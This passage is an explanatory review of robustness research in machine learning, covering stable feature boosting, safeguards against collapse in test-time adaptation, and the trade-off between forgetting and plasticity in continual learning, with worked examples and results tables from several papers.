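*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to use unstable features in a new domain without any labels from that domain. The method, stable feature boosting, keeps the unstable features during training but separates them from the stable ones. A predictor that uses only stable features then guides the training of a second predictor, which learns to use the unstable ones in the new domain.

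The training objective has four parts. It rewards good predictions from the stable features alone, and good joint predictions when each training domain has its own classifier for the unstable features. It also includes an invariance penalty on the stable predictor and a penalty on overlap between the two sets of features. The developer then calibrates the stable predictor, so that it's right 75% of the time when it reports 75%. In the new domain, the method takes five steps:

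1. Use the stable predictor's probabilities as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled data.
2. Estimate how accurate the pseudo-labels are in each class, using the stable predictor's own confidence.
3. Train a classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct that classifier's probabilities for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
5. Combine the stable and the corrected unstable predictions.

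Step 3 has to leave out the stable features, because a joint classifier could match the pseudo-labels perfectly by copying the stable predictor, without using any other features.

The correction in step 4 is

P(Y = 1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where X_U stands for the unstable features, Ŷ is a pseudo-label drawn with the stable predictor's probability, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the chances that it is right in classes 0 and 1.

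In the coloured digits example, shape gives the right class 75% of the time, so the stable predictor assigns 75% probability to one class and 25% to the other. A pseudo-label drawn from these probabilities is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. In the test domain, 90% of green digits belong to the first class, but on average only 60% of them are pseudo-labelled as that class. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.9, which is the true proportion, without using any labels from the test domain.

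To combine the two predictions, the method adds their log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of the class's overall frequency. If a green digit has a shape from the second class, colour favours the first class by 9 to 1 and shape favours the second by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 1 for the first class, a probability of 75%.

The denominator, ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, measures how much can be learned from a stable predictor. It is 0.64 for a calibrated predictor whose predictions are always 90% or 10%, 0.25 for one whose predictions are 75% or 25%, and 0.01 for one whose predictions are 55% or 45%. Dividing by 0.01 turns an error of 0.1 percentage points in the raw estimate into an error of 10 points. With enough unlabelled data, a model can learn the best use of the unstable features from even a very weak stable predictor, but the amount needed grows quickly as the predictor's outputs get closer to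 50%.

An underconfident shape predictor causes a different error. Suppose robust training makes it report 60% confidence when it is right 75% of the time. The method then underestimates the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, and the corrected probability for green digits comes out at 150%, which the method caps at 100%. This makes the colour classifier overconfident, which is why the calibration step is necessary.

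### What the method assumes and achieves

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The stable features have the same relation to the label in the new domain as in training.
- They give at least some information about the label there.
- Within a domain, the stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known.

A small example from the paper shows why the last assumption matters. The stable and unstable features are independent coin flips. In one domain the label is 1 exactly when both features are 1, and in another it is 1 exactly when the stable feature is 1 and the unstable one is 0. The unlabelled data and the stable predictor are identical in the two domains, so they don't indicate which way to use the unstable feature.

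The first assumption is the most dangerous, because the developer can't check it without labels. If shape became misleading in a new domain, the method would also learn to use colour the wrong way round.

On the coloured digits, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.6% for the stable predictor alone. Adaptation without the correction or calibration raised this to 78.0%, and adding both raised it to 84.9%. Using the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels, for five rounds in total, raised it to 88.7%, although the theory doesn't cover repeated rounds. Adapting with true labels gave 89.0%, only 0.3 percentage points more. The team chose the strength of the invariance penalty using labelled data from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have.

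Gains were smaller on less artificial data. On PACS, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points in each of the four visual styles. On Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, it raised accuracy only from 89.8% to 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for both ERM and IRM. The team argues that the method can help only where enforcing stability helps. A lower learning rate and early stopping had improved ERM on Camelyon17 by about 20 points, far more than any of the methods for handling unstable features.

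In a simulation that broke the independence assumption, accuracy still rose from 74.9% to 88.6%, so the assumption, though sufficient, is apparently not always necessary.

### When a conservative model adapts better

In one test from the same paper, conservatism made adaptation safer. The test varied how often colour matched the rule it followed in training, then had ERM and IRM models retrain on their own pseudo-labels.

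| Method | Colour follows the rule in 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.5% | 88.5% | 52.5% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| ERM, all layers retrained | 100.0% | 90.0% | 50.1% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| IRM | 70.6% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| IRM, last layer retrained | 70.8% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| IRM, all layers retrained | 99.6% | 89.4% | 63.5% | 87.2% | 98.2% |
| Stable feature boosting | 100.0% | 90.5% | 69.2% | 88.7% | 98.9% |

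The ERM model relied on colour, so when the link between colour and label reversed, its pseudo-labels were mostly wrong and retraining on them removed what little accuracy it had. The IRM model's pseudo-labels were based on shape and were right about 70% of the time in every domain. That was enough for it to learn the new meaning of colour, even when the old link was always wrong. But where colour carried no information, retraining all layers lowered its accuracy by six points, a loss that stable feature boosting avoided.

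Retraining only IRM's last layer on pseudo-labels brought no improvement. The featuriser may have dropped colour, or the layer's predictions may already have matched its own pseudo-labels. Retraining the layer on true labels would show which explanation is right.

On ordinary images, the advantage of a conservative start mostly disappears. When Eastwood, Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of self-training on PACS, ERM and IRM both gained less than a point on photographs and lost two to three points on sketches. *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance* (2022) adapted a model trained for another kind of invariance. T3A, which classifies test images by their distance to an average example of each class, left the model's accuracy on PACS at 86.6%. Two versions of Tent, an entropy-minimisation method, lowered it to 85.8% and 84.0%. On VLCS, another collection of photographs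 from four sources, the two Tent versions lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 71.7% and 74.5%. An invariant model can get worse when it adapts, but these drops can't be attributed to the invariance without the same test on an ordinary model.

Simpler updates can do better. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) started from a model trained with MixStyle, which blends the styles of training images. Recalculating the averages the network uses to rescale its features raised accuracy on PACS from 83.1% to 84.3%. But with only eight test images at a time, both this method and Tent did worse than no adaptation.

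The strongest evidence for robust training comes from transfer learning, in which a developer retrains a network on labelled data for a new task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 12 classification tasks and on detecting and outlining objects in images. The adversarially trained networks matched or beat the ordinary ones throughout, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

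This seems to conflict with *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, which found that adversarial training makes networks drop features. Both can be true if the remaining features are more useful for new tasks than the dropped ones. The transfer result is also weak evidence about invariance penalties, because adversarial training discourages features that a tiny change to an image can alter. An invariance penalty instead discourages features whose relation to the label varies between domains, and those are often the ones that need a new weight after a shift. The transferred networks also had labels to learn from, so flat predictions did not stop them from adapting.

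### Limiting the adaptation itself

A model that learns from its own predictions can also fail in a way developers call collapse. Wrong predictions lead to bad updates, which produce more wrong predictions, until the model assigns almost every input to a few classes. Developers guard against this by limiting how far or how long the model can adapt. The strength of that limit is a second protection parameter, and it too can be set too high or too low.

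*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) studies a common safeguard that uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the teacher's predictions. After each student update, the teacher's parameters become β times their old values plus 1 − β times the student's. At β = 1 the teacher never changes, and at the usual setting of 0.999 it moves a thousandth of the way towards the student each time.

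The original model's direct share of the teacher is βⁿ after n updates. Even at the usual, seemingly cautious setting of β = 0.999, this share falls to 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The team tested both settings on ImageNet-C, which adds corruption such as blur and noise to ImageNet photographs. They used the standard sequence of corruptions, then repeated it 20 times. The unadapted model's accuracy was 18.0%.

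| Training signal and teacher | Standard sequence | 20 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the teacher's predictions, β = 0.999 | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Matching the teacher's predictions, fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Comparing features of image pairs, β = 0.999 | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Comparing features of image pairs, fixed teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% |

The fixed teacher reduced performance by at most 0.1 points on the short sequence and prevented collapse on the long one. The student can still learn, and with the second training signal it became clearly better than its teacher. With one existing method, an intermediate setting (β = 0.9999) beat the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100. The best setting therefore depends on how long the model will run, which a developer may not know. Continual learning has the same conflict between stability and plasticity.

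Other safeguards filter the samples, restrict the updates or reset the model. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared them on long streams of images whose corruption changes gradually, at three levels of difficulty. ETA skips samples with unreliable predictions, and EATA also keeps important parameters close to their original values. ROID repeatedly blends the original parameters back into the model. Fixed resets restore the original model every 1,000 batches.

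| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| ETA with fixed resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with adaptive resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Filtering alone didn't stop ETA from ending up worse on the hard stream than the model it started from, and neither did restricting its updates. Fixed resets prevented this, but they slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the easier streams, where it was in no danger of collapse. PeTTA, which tightens its limits as the model moves away from the original, avoided collapse on the hard stream, with 6.0% accuracy. On the easy stream it reached only 36.9%, three points above no adaptation and 13 below ROID.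 PeTTA differs from ROID in other ways, so the limits may not account for the whole gap.

A reset also discards useful learning. Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of ETA's fixed resets on the hard stream reduced accuracy, by 11.55 points on average. The model then took an average of 214 of the 1,000 batches between resets to recover. The helpful resets raised accuracy by only 4.32 points on average, so most of the benefit came from preventing later collapse. Because a reset returns the model to its original accuracy, there is good reason to start from a model that already copes reasonably well with the new domain.

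The adaptive version resets only when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, compared with their recent average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and resets more layers when the concentration is worse. Harmful resets were almost as common as before, at 38%, but performance fell by only 2.50 points and recovered within 32 batches. The team tuned the method on a small part of the hard stream, which may have improved its results there.

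The timing of resets still matters. On a repeating sequence of four severe corruptions, ETA averaged 35.9% accuracy without resets and 36.9% with adaptive resets. Waiting to reset until the concentration exceeded its recent average by 0.01 lowered accuracy to 28.3%, because by then the method had stored damaged parameters and kept pulling the model back towards them.

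## Continual learning: protecting old tasks against learning new ones

In test-time adaptation, developers can prevent collapse by keeping a model close to one starting point. Continual learning is harder because the model has to stay accurate on every task it has learned, and the number of tasks keeps growing. A hospital group might train a single model on each hospital's records in turn. The usual safeguards hold the model's parameters near their old values or mix old data into the new training. Both methods reduce forgetting but can make the next task harder to learn.

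### Measuring forgetting and plasticity

Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, give a common formula for forgetting. If a(k, i) is the accuracy on task k after training on task i, and T is the number of tasks, forgetting is the average of

max over i of a(k, i) − a(k, T)

over every task except the last. A model that reaches 90% on the first hospital and has fallen to 70% by the end has forgotten 20 points there. Backward transfer is a related measure with the opposite sign. It is the average change in accuracy on old tasks since the model learned them, so a positive value means that later tasks helped.

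The usual measure of plasticity is the accuracy on each new task right after training on it, averaged over tasks. Stability scores mean little without it, because a model that never learns anything also shows no forgetting. The final average accuracy over all tasks reflects both stability and plasticity, so a low score can come from forgetting old tasks or from learning new ones badly.

New-task accuracy can also fall because later tasks are harder. A fairer measure is regret, here the accuracy gap between the model and a fresh network trained on the same new task. Many benchmarks also introduce new classes with each task and require the model to choose among all the classes so far. This increases the number of possible wrong answers, so accuracy can fall even if the model learns as well as before.

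### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for old tasks. After the old task, the developer stores each parameter's value θᵢ* and an importance score Fᵢ. Training on the new task then minimises

L_new(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task and λ is the protection parameter. The importance score is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information. To estimate it, the developer takes the derivative of the log-probability of each old example's label with respect to the parameter, squares it and averages over the examples. A parameter that barely affects those probabilities has a score near zero and can change freely.

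The simplest case has one parameter, θ, with an importance of 1. The old task's target is 0 and the new task's target is 1, so training minimises (θ − 1)² + λθ². The solution is θ = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | θ | Squared error, old task | Squared error, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduces the old task's error by 0.75 and increases the new task's error by 0.25. Raising it from 4 to 9 reduces the old task's error by only 0.03 and increases the new task's by 0.17.

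A fixed λ also becomes more restrictive as tasks accumulate. If the model has learned nine old tasks, all with a target of 0, and each adds its own penalty, λ = 1 gives θ = 0.1. This minimises the average error over all ten tasks, but θ = 0.5 still minimises the worst-case error. Protecting old tasks is therefore different from protecting the worst case. At θ = 0.1 the new task has the largest error, so a worst-case method would give it more weight.

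The tasks conflict only because both depend on the same parameter. Suppose the new task's prediction is θ + φ, where φ is a second parameter that the old task doesn't use. EWC then leaves θ at 0 and moves φ to 1, and both errors are zero for any positive λ. A large network may have many such parameters, so a strong penalty need not make it much worse at learning. But EWC measures importance only at the old solution, so the penalty may overestimate or underestimate the damage from larger changes.

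### More replay, less forgetting

Replay avoids this approximation by storing some old examples, called exemplars, and mixing them into later training. The number stored is also a protection parameter. Researchers usually store few, often 20 per class, but Cho and colleagues argue that storage is now cheap compared with computation. They cite prices of under $25 a month for a terabyte of storage and over $30 an hour for a cloud machine with eight A100 processors.

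They divided CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes and varied the number of stored images per class from 20 to 500. The table gives accuracy over all classes after the last task. Replay and retraining use the same stored and new images, but replay continues from the previous task's parameters while retraining starts from scratch.

| Stored images per class | Share of old data | Replay | Retraining from scratch |
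|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 20% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| 200 | 40% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 300 | 60% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 80% | 75.7% | 78.9% |

As the memory grew, forgetting fell sharply and complicated methods lost most of their advantage over plain replay. FOSTER, which enlarges the network during training, was 17.6 points ahead of plain replay with 20 stored images per class, but only 1.6 points ahead with 400, where it took several times as long to train.

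At the same time, accuracy on new tasks declined. Cho and colleagues conclude that with a large memory, the main problem shifts from forgetting to loss of plasticity. With every old image in memory, the training loss also fell more slowly than when they reset the parameters before each task.

Part of their explanation is that new data make up a smaller share of training. The tenth task adds 5,000 new images. If training samples evenly from all available images, the new ones make up 74% of the samples when the memory holds 20 images per old class, 22% when it holds 200, and 10% when it holds all 500. In the one-parameter case, a 10% share for the new task gives θ = 0.1, the same as EWC with λ = 9.

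They also argue that old and new gradients become closely aligned, which makes the updates smaller. Alignment alone can't shrink the updates, because the average of two identical gradients is as large as either one. The updates shrink only if the old examples' gradients are small, which they will be when the model already fits those examples.

With up to 200 images per class, continuing from the old parameters scored 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than retraining, presumably because those parameters retained information from discarded images. With 300 or more, the old parameters had little left to add, and continuing from them scored about three points lower.

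New-task accuracy is harder to interpret here. With a small memory, a classifier tends to favour the most recent classes because it sees many more examples of them. This raises its accuracy on the new task and lowers it on the old ones. A larger memory corrects the bias, so new-task accuracy can fall even if the network learns the new classes equally well.

### Recovering plasticity and testing language models

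Cho and colleagues' remedy, weight space consolidation, first trains briefly on the new task and scores each parameter by the size and consistency of its gradients. It leaves the top 20% at their new values and moves the rest halfway back to their values before the task. For the remainder of training, it averages the parameters over time, which tends to give a more stable solution.

With 200 images per class, this raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.5%, at about the same training cost as replay. In a separate test, partial resets alone gave 70.8%, averaging alone gave 72.3%, and the two together gave 73.6%. The resets helped only when combined with averaging. They also move parameters back towards the old solution, so the gain isn't clear evidence that the network had become easier to change.

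They ran a similar experiment with an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.2, a language model, on eight tasks in sequence, including answering science questions, summarising meetings and completing code. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over all eight tasks at the end of the sequence.

| Share of old data stored | Plain replay | Weight space consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
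| 40% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Fine-tuning without replay scored 0.35, so storing 20% of the old data brought no benefit by itself. Plain replay stopped improving beyond 40%, but training time rose from 351 minutes at 40% to 449 at 80%. Too much replay may interfere with new learning, but the final scores reflect both new learning and forgetting, so they can't confirm this. The results were also uneven. On the task of classifying monetary policy statements, plain replay scored 0.01, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.13 as the memory grew.

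### Losing plasticity without protecting anything

A network can also lose plasticity when the developer makes no attempt to preserve old tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a small image network on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two ImageNet classes. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the network trained for 250 passes through the training set. The team reset the output layer between tasks and used neither replay nor a penalty for changing old parameters.

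Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, so the error rate roughly doubled. By then the network was doing about as well as a linear model. At the largest of the three learning rates shown, accuracy started high and fell quickly, while at the smaller ones it rose over the first few tasks before falling. The classes came in random order, so the later tasks weren't systematically harder.

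This decline can't come from protecting old tasks, because nothing protected them. It also has a different remedy. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, substantially reduced the loss of plasticity, especially when the team also added small random changes to the parameters. EWC's penalty looks similar, but it pulls parameters towards their old values rather than towards zero. A developer who sees a penalty improve new learning in one experiment and worsen it in another should therefore check which values it pulls the parameters towards.

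Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to new random values. It appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely. Two common training tools, the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity considerably worse, so poor learning of new tasks in a system that also uses replay may be unrelated to the replay.

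### Making stored examples harder

When the replay memory is small, the model also sees the same stored examples so often that it can memorise them while still forgetting the rest of the old data. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Task-free Continual Learning by Distributionally Robust Memory Evolution*, address this with DRO. They treat the true distribution of old data as uncertain and train on the worst distribution within a KL radius ε of the stored data.

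In practice, the algorithm alters the stored images themselves. For each new batch of data, it takes these steps:

1. Draw a batch of stored examples.
2. Change their inputs slightly in the direction that raises the model's loss, keeping the labels the same.
3. Repeat the change several times, usually five, while adding random noise or pushing the examples apart to keep them varied.
4. Update the model on the altered old examples and the new batch together.
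5. Decide at random which new examples to add to the memory, and keep the stored originals unaltered.

A second term in the objective favours alterations that change the model's parameters in a similar way to the original examples, so training on the altered batch does not move the model in an unrelated direction.

In the one-parameter case, this resembles replacing the stored target of 0 with a harder one. An adversary that can move the target by 0.2 moves it to −0.2, away from the prediction. Equal weight on the two tasks then gives θ = 0.4 instead of 0.5. The error on the real old task falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the error on the new one rises from 0.25 to 0.36, the same result as raising λ from 1 to 1.5. This comparison assumes that the original example represented the old task accurately. If the model has merely memorised that example, harder examples may restore protection that ordinary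 replay has lost.

Wang and colleagues tested two main ways of keeping the examples varied, noise and repulsion, and a third that adds momentum. They used five tasks from CIFAR-10 and 20 each from CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The memory held 500 images for CIFAR-10, 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for MiniImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
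| Replay | 33.3% | 20.1% | 24.8% |
| Replay, harder examples with noise | 37.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Replay, harder examples with repulsion | 36.5% | 21.3% | 27.6% |
| Replay with ordinary data augmentation | 46.3% | 18.3% | 30.8% |
| Augmentation and harder examples with repulsion | 47.9% | 19.9% | 32.2% |

The new method improved on plain replay by 1 to 4 points, and on CIFAR-100 the gain was about the size of the variation between runs. Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating and flipping the stored images, helped much more on two of the three datasets. Adding the new method to augmentation gained another 1 to 2 points, but it took three to four times as long to train as plain replay, so augmentation is worth trying first.

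These results don't show how ε affects the trade-off. Wang and colleagues replaced the limit with a penalty and reported results only for a penalty weight of 1. They did vary the step size and the number of steps, which also affect how far the examples move. On MiniImageNet, cutting the step size from 0.005 to 0.0001 raised accuracy only from 26.9% to 27.5%, and using three, five or seven steps also made little difference. The method is therefore easy to tune within this range, but the size of the worst-case alterations doesn't seem to explain much of the gain. They reported no separate accuracy on new tasks, so whether the method reduces plasticity is also unknown.

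### Adding a worst-case term

Stored data can also help a model prepare for environments it hasn't seen. Kim and Saad (2023), in *Analysis of the Memorization and Generalization Capabilities of AI Agents*, propose minimising

average risk over past environments + ρ × largest risk in any environment.

The first term preserves what the model has learned, and ρ sets how much the worst case counts.

Suppose nine past environments have a target of 0 and the latest has a target of 1. If the worst case is taken over only these ten, the optimal prediction is θ = (0.1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ) for ρ up to 0.8, where θ reaches 0.5. With ρ = 0, the prediction is 0.1, and the error is 0.81 on the new environment and 0.01 on each old one. Raising ρ to 0.5 moves the prediction to 0.4, which lowers the new environment's error to 0.36 and raises each old one's to 0.16. A worst-case term can therefore increase plasticity,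 because the model often performs worst on the newest environment.

The largest risk over all possible environments is unknown, so Kim and Saad replace it with the α-quantile that Eastwood and colleagues use. At each step, the algorithm computes the model's risk on the current batch and on several batches from memory, fits a normal distribution to those risks and estimates a high quantile. It then updates the model to reduce the average loss on another batch from memory plus ρ times that quantile. The method needs no environment labels, but a batch from memory can mix several environments, so the spread of risks between batches may understate the spread between environments.

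The main test used handwritten digits at seven rotations, from 0° to 150°, with one rotation left out of training, ρ set to 0.5 and α set to 0.9999. When the missing rotation was 150°, the method's accuracy on it was 60.1%, compared with 54.1% for plain replay and 51.4% for an online version of EWC. Average accuracy over all seven rotations was 87.1%, compared with 84.8% and 82.7%. When the missing rotation was 50°, which lies between rotations in the training data, the method beat plain replay by only about 0.4 percentage points on either measure.

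They varied α but reported results for only one value of ρ.

| α | Average accuracy, all rotations | Accuracy, unseen 150° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81.6% | 51.5% |
| 0.5 | 83.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 57.8% |
| 0.99 | 86.6% | 58.8% |
| 0.9999 | 87.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.99999 | 86.4% | 59.2% |

At α = 0.5, the normal approximation reduces to the average risk, and accuracy on the unseen rotation was almost the same as for plain replay. The gain at higher α therefore probably comes from penalising differences between batches. Since ρ multiplies this penalty, raising α gives some idea of what a larger ρ would do, although ρ also affects the weight on average risk.

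Kim and Saad warn that too high an α can produce "overly-conservative models that cannot adapt to dynamic changes". Their evidence is the last row of the table, where accuracy on the unseen rotation drops by 0.9 points. The results for both settings varied by 1.3 points between runs, so the drop could easily be chance. In the rest of the table, protection improves both measures. In any case, the test measures a trained model's accuracy on an unseen rotation, not how quickly it would learn that rotation from new data.

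They also report that as the memory grew, the model did better on the unseen rotation and worse on the stored examples. Cho and colleagues found that a larger memory reduced forgetting, but they measured accuracy on separate test images from old tasks. The two results are compatible because a model can fit the examples in a large memory less closely and still be more accurate on new images from the old tasks.

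Kim and Saad's theoretical evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the experimental evidence. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the model is close to the best solution in every stored environment. The bound falls as the number of environments grows, but that doesn't mean performance must get worse. The proof also assumes that one solution is optimal for all the stored environments and that the loss is strongly convex, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

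### A different balance for each user

A single λ or ρ gives every user of the model the same balance. *IBCL* (Lu, Caprio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film recommendation system that learns about science fiction and then about documentaries. Alice likes both equally, while Bob watches only documentaries and doesn't mind if the model forgets science fiction. A developer could retrain on stored data with different weights for each user, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many users.

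Their method, Imprecise Bayesian Continual Learning, produces a model for each preference without retraining. It keeps probability distributions over the network's parameters instead of a single set of values:

1. Start with several prior distributions, three in the experiments.
2. When a task arrives, use its data to update each prior to a posterior. These posteriors become the priors for the next task.
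3. Store each new posterior, unless it lies within a distance d of one already stored, in which case use the stored one instead.
4. Ask the user for a preference vector, which is a list of weights over the tasks that add up to one.
5. Mix the stored posteriors using those weights, find the smallest region that contains, say, 99% of the mixture's probability, and draw models from that region.

If a user weights two tasks 0.8 and 0.2, and each task has two stored posteriors, the posteriors get weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. All possible mixtures of the stored posteriors form a credal set. The user's preference selects one distribution from this set, whereas a worst-case method would guard against every distribution in it.

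The main theorem is that the best parameters for a preference lie in the 99% region with a probability of at least 99%. It assumes that all tasks have the same inputs and labels, and that their distributions belong to a common family and lie within a fixed Wasserstein distance of each other. The probability is also calculated under the mixture that the method has chosen, so the region can miss the best parameters if that mixture is wrong.

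The one-parameter case shows how this can happen. Suppose the two tasks have equal amounts of data and the initial prior has almost no influence. The first posterior is centred on 0. The second is centred on 0.5 because it combines the new data with what the method learned from the first task. Bob puts all his weight on the second task, so the best model for him is at 1, but he gets models near 0.5. If the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, its 99% region runs from about 0.24 to 0.76 and excludes 1. Sequential updating partly protects the old task, and no preference vector can remove that protection. The requirement that tasks be similar should keep this error small, but the theorem does not quantify it.

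Lu and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and one collection of newsgroup posts, with 5 to 15 tasks each and ten random preferences per task. They report improvements of up to 45% in average accuracy per task, compared with a maximum of 23% in an earlier version of the paper. The 45% comes from a comparison with L2P, which learns a prompt for each task. L2P wasn't designed to handle preferences, and Lu and colleagues describe its performance as too poor to be acceptable. They also report backward transfer that was slightly negative at first and then near zero or positive.

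On CelebA, the new method took 28,614 batch updates to produce models for ten preferences at the last task, compared with 99,747 for methods that retrain on stored data. Retraining for a single preference would take about 9,975 updates, so the new method saves computation once users request models for three or more preferences.

Some models drawn from a region perform badly. The team plotted the best and the average of ten sampled models, but a user would need labelled data to know which one was best. The team suggests shrinking the region to avoid poor models, but in their tests performance fell as the region shrank. The image experiments used features extracted beforehand by a fixed network, so they provide little evidence about whether a deep network can keep learning new features while protecting old tasks.

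### Is conservatism the cause?

None of these experiments fully isolates conservatism as the cause of poorer learning on new tasks. Cho and colleagues come closest, because they varied the size of the memory and measured accuracy on new tasks. But a larger memory also changes the classifier's bias towards recent classes and lengthens training. Their comparison with retraining holds the data fixed, but the retrained network also avoids any loss of plasticity from long training. Dohare and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks first trained on part of a dataset ended up less accurate than networks trained on all of it from the start, even though there were no old tasks to protect.

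In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) surveyed how a network's training history affects its later learning. They found no agreed test for separating the effects of the optimiser's stored state, the order and replay of data, and the path the parameters have taken. They recommend changing one of these at a time in pairs of runs that share the same random seed, for example by resetting only the optimiser at the start of a task.

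The same approach could isolate the effect of protection. At the start of a new task, a researcher would train several copies of the trained network for the same number of updates, each with a different λ, including zero, and would also train a fresh network on the task. The gap between the fresh network and the copy with λ = 0 would measure the plasticity lost through earlier training, and the gap between that copy and the others would measure the further loss caused by protection. In the one-parameter case, the first gap is zero, so the whole new-task error of 0.81 at λ = 9 comes from protection. For a real network, the researcher should score the new task using only that task's classes, so that bias towards old or new classes doesn't affect the result.

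For replay, the researcher would also have to separate the size of the memory from the share of old data in each batch. Wang and colleagues' algorithm already partly does this, because every update weights one stored batch and one new batch equally, however large the memory is. A developer can likewise keep a large, varied memory while setting the share of new data high enough for the model to learn the next task.

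## Choosing the level of protection, or leaving it to the user

Every method so far has a setting that someone has to choose, such as a radius, a quantile or the share of old data in each batch. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest average error on held-out data. This works poorly for a setting that controls protection, because average error gives no extra weight to very bad outcomes. In the two-domain example, a developer who did this with the usual 10% of held-out cases from B would choose c = 1, which gives no protection. Developers need a rule that also takes bad outcomes into account, or a model that lets the user choose.

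### Choosing a confidence level

One option is to set the radius from a confidence level. Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts*, apply this to the mixture of domains. They assume that the list of domains is complete and that only their shares are uncertain. If p̂ is the set of shares in the training data, their uncertainty set contains every set of shares p for which

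KL(p̂‖p) ≤ [K log₂(n + 1) + log₂(1/(1 − β))]/n,

where K is the number of domains, n the number of examples and β the confidence level. The method then minimises the largest regret over this set. It approaches ERM as n grows. As β approaches 100%, the set grows to include every mixture, and the method minimises the largest regret in any single domain.

In the two-domain example, with 100 cases and 95% confidence, the new formula allows B's share to be as high as 31%, which gives a prediction of 3.1. The rule of two standard errors gave a limit of 16% and a prediction of 1.6. The new limit is higher because the formula holds for any sample size and any true shares, while the simpler rule is an approximation for large samples. With 10,000 cases, the new formula's limit falls to 12% and the prediction to 1.2.

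The confidence level can have surprisingly little effect on the protection. Osama and colleagues tested the method on a stock-ordering problem with ten domains and 400 examples. The first term in the brackets is then 86, while the second is 3 at 90% confidence and 7 at 99%, so the higher confidence level enlarges the radius by less than 4%. The number of domains and the sample size determine nearly all of the protection.

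In that test, one domain supplied about 70% of the data. The table shows approximate regret under the training mixture and in the worst domain.

| Method | Regret, training mixture | Regret, worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23 | 105 |
| Minimising the largest risk | 25 | 80 |
| Confidence set, 99% | 28 | 60 |

Compared with ERM, the confidence set reduced regret in the worst domain by 43% and raised it under the training mixture by 22%. This is a good trade-off for a shop that might face the worst domain often. But like other confidence levels, this one protects only against sampling error, not against a domain missing from the list.

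### Resampling the training data

Gotoh and colleagues instead use the bootstrap, which creates datasets by drawing examples from the original one with replacement. The developer trains on each of these datasets at several values of the protection parameter, δ, and uses the results to estimate the mean and variance of the reward on new data for each value. The developer can then plot the mean and variance against each other to get a mean-variance frontier, and pick a value of δ from it.

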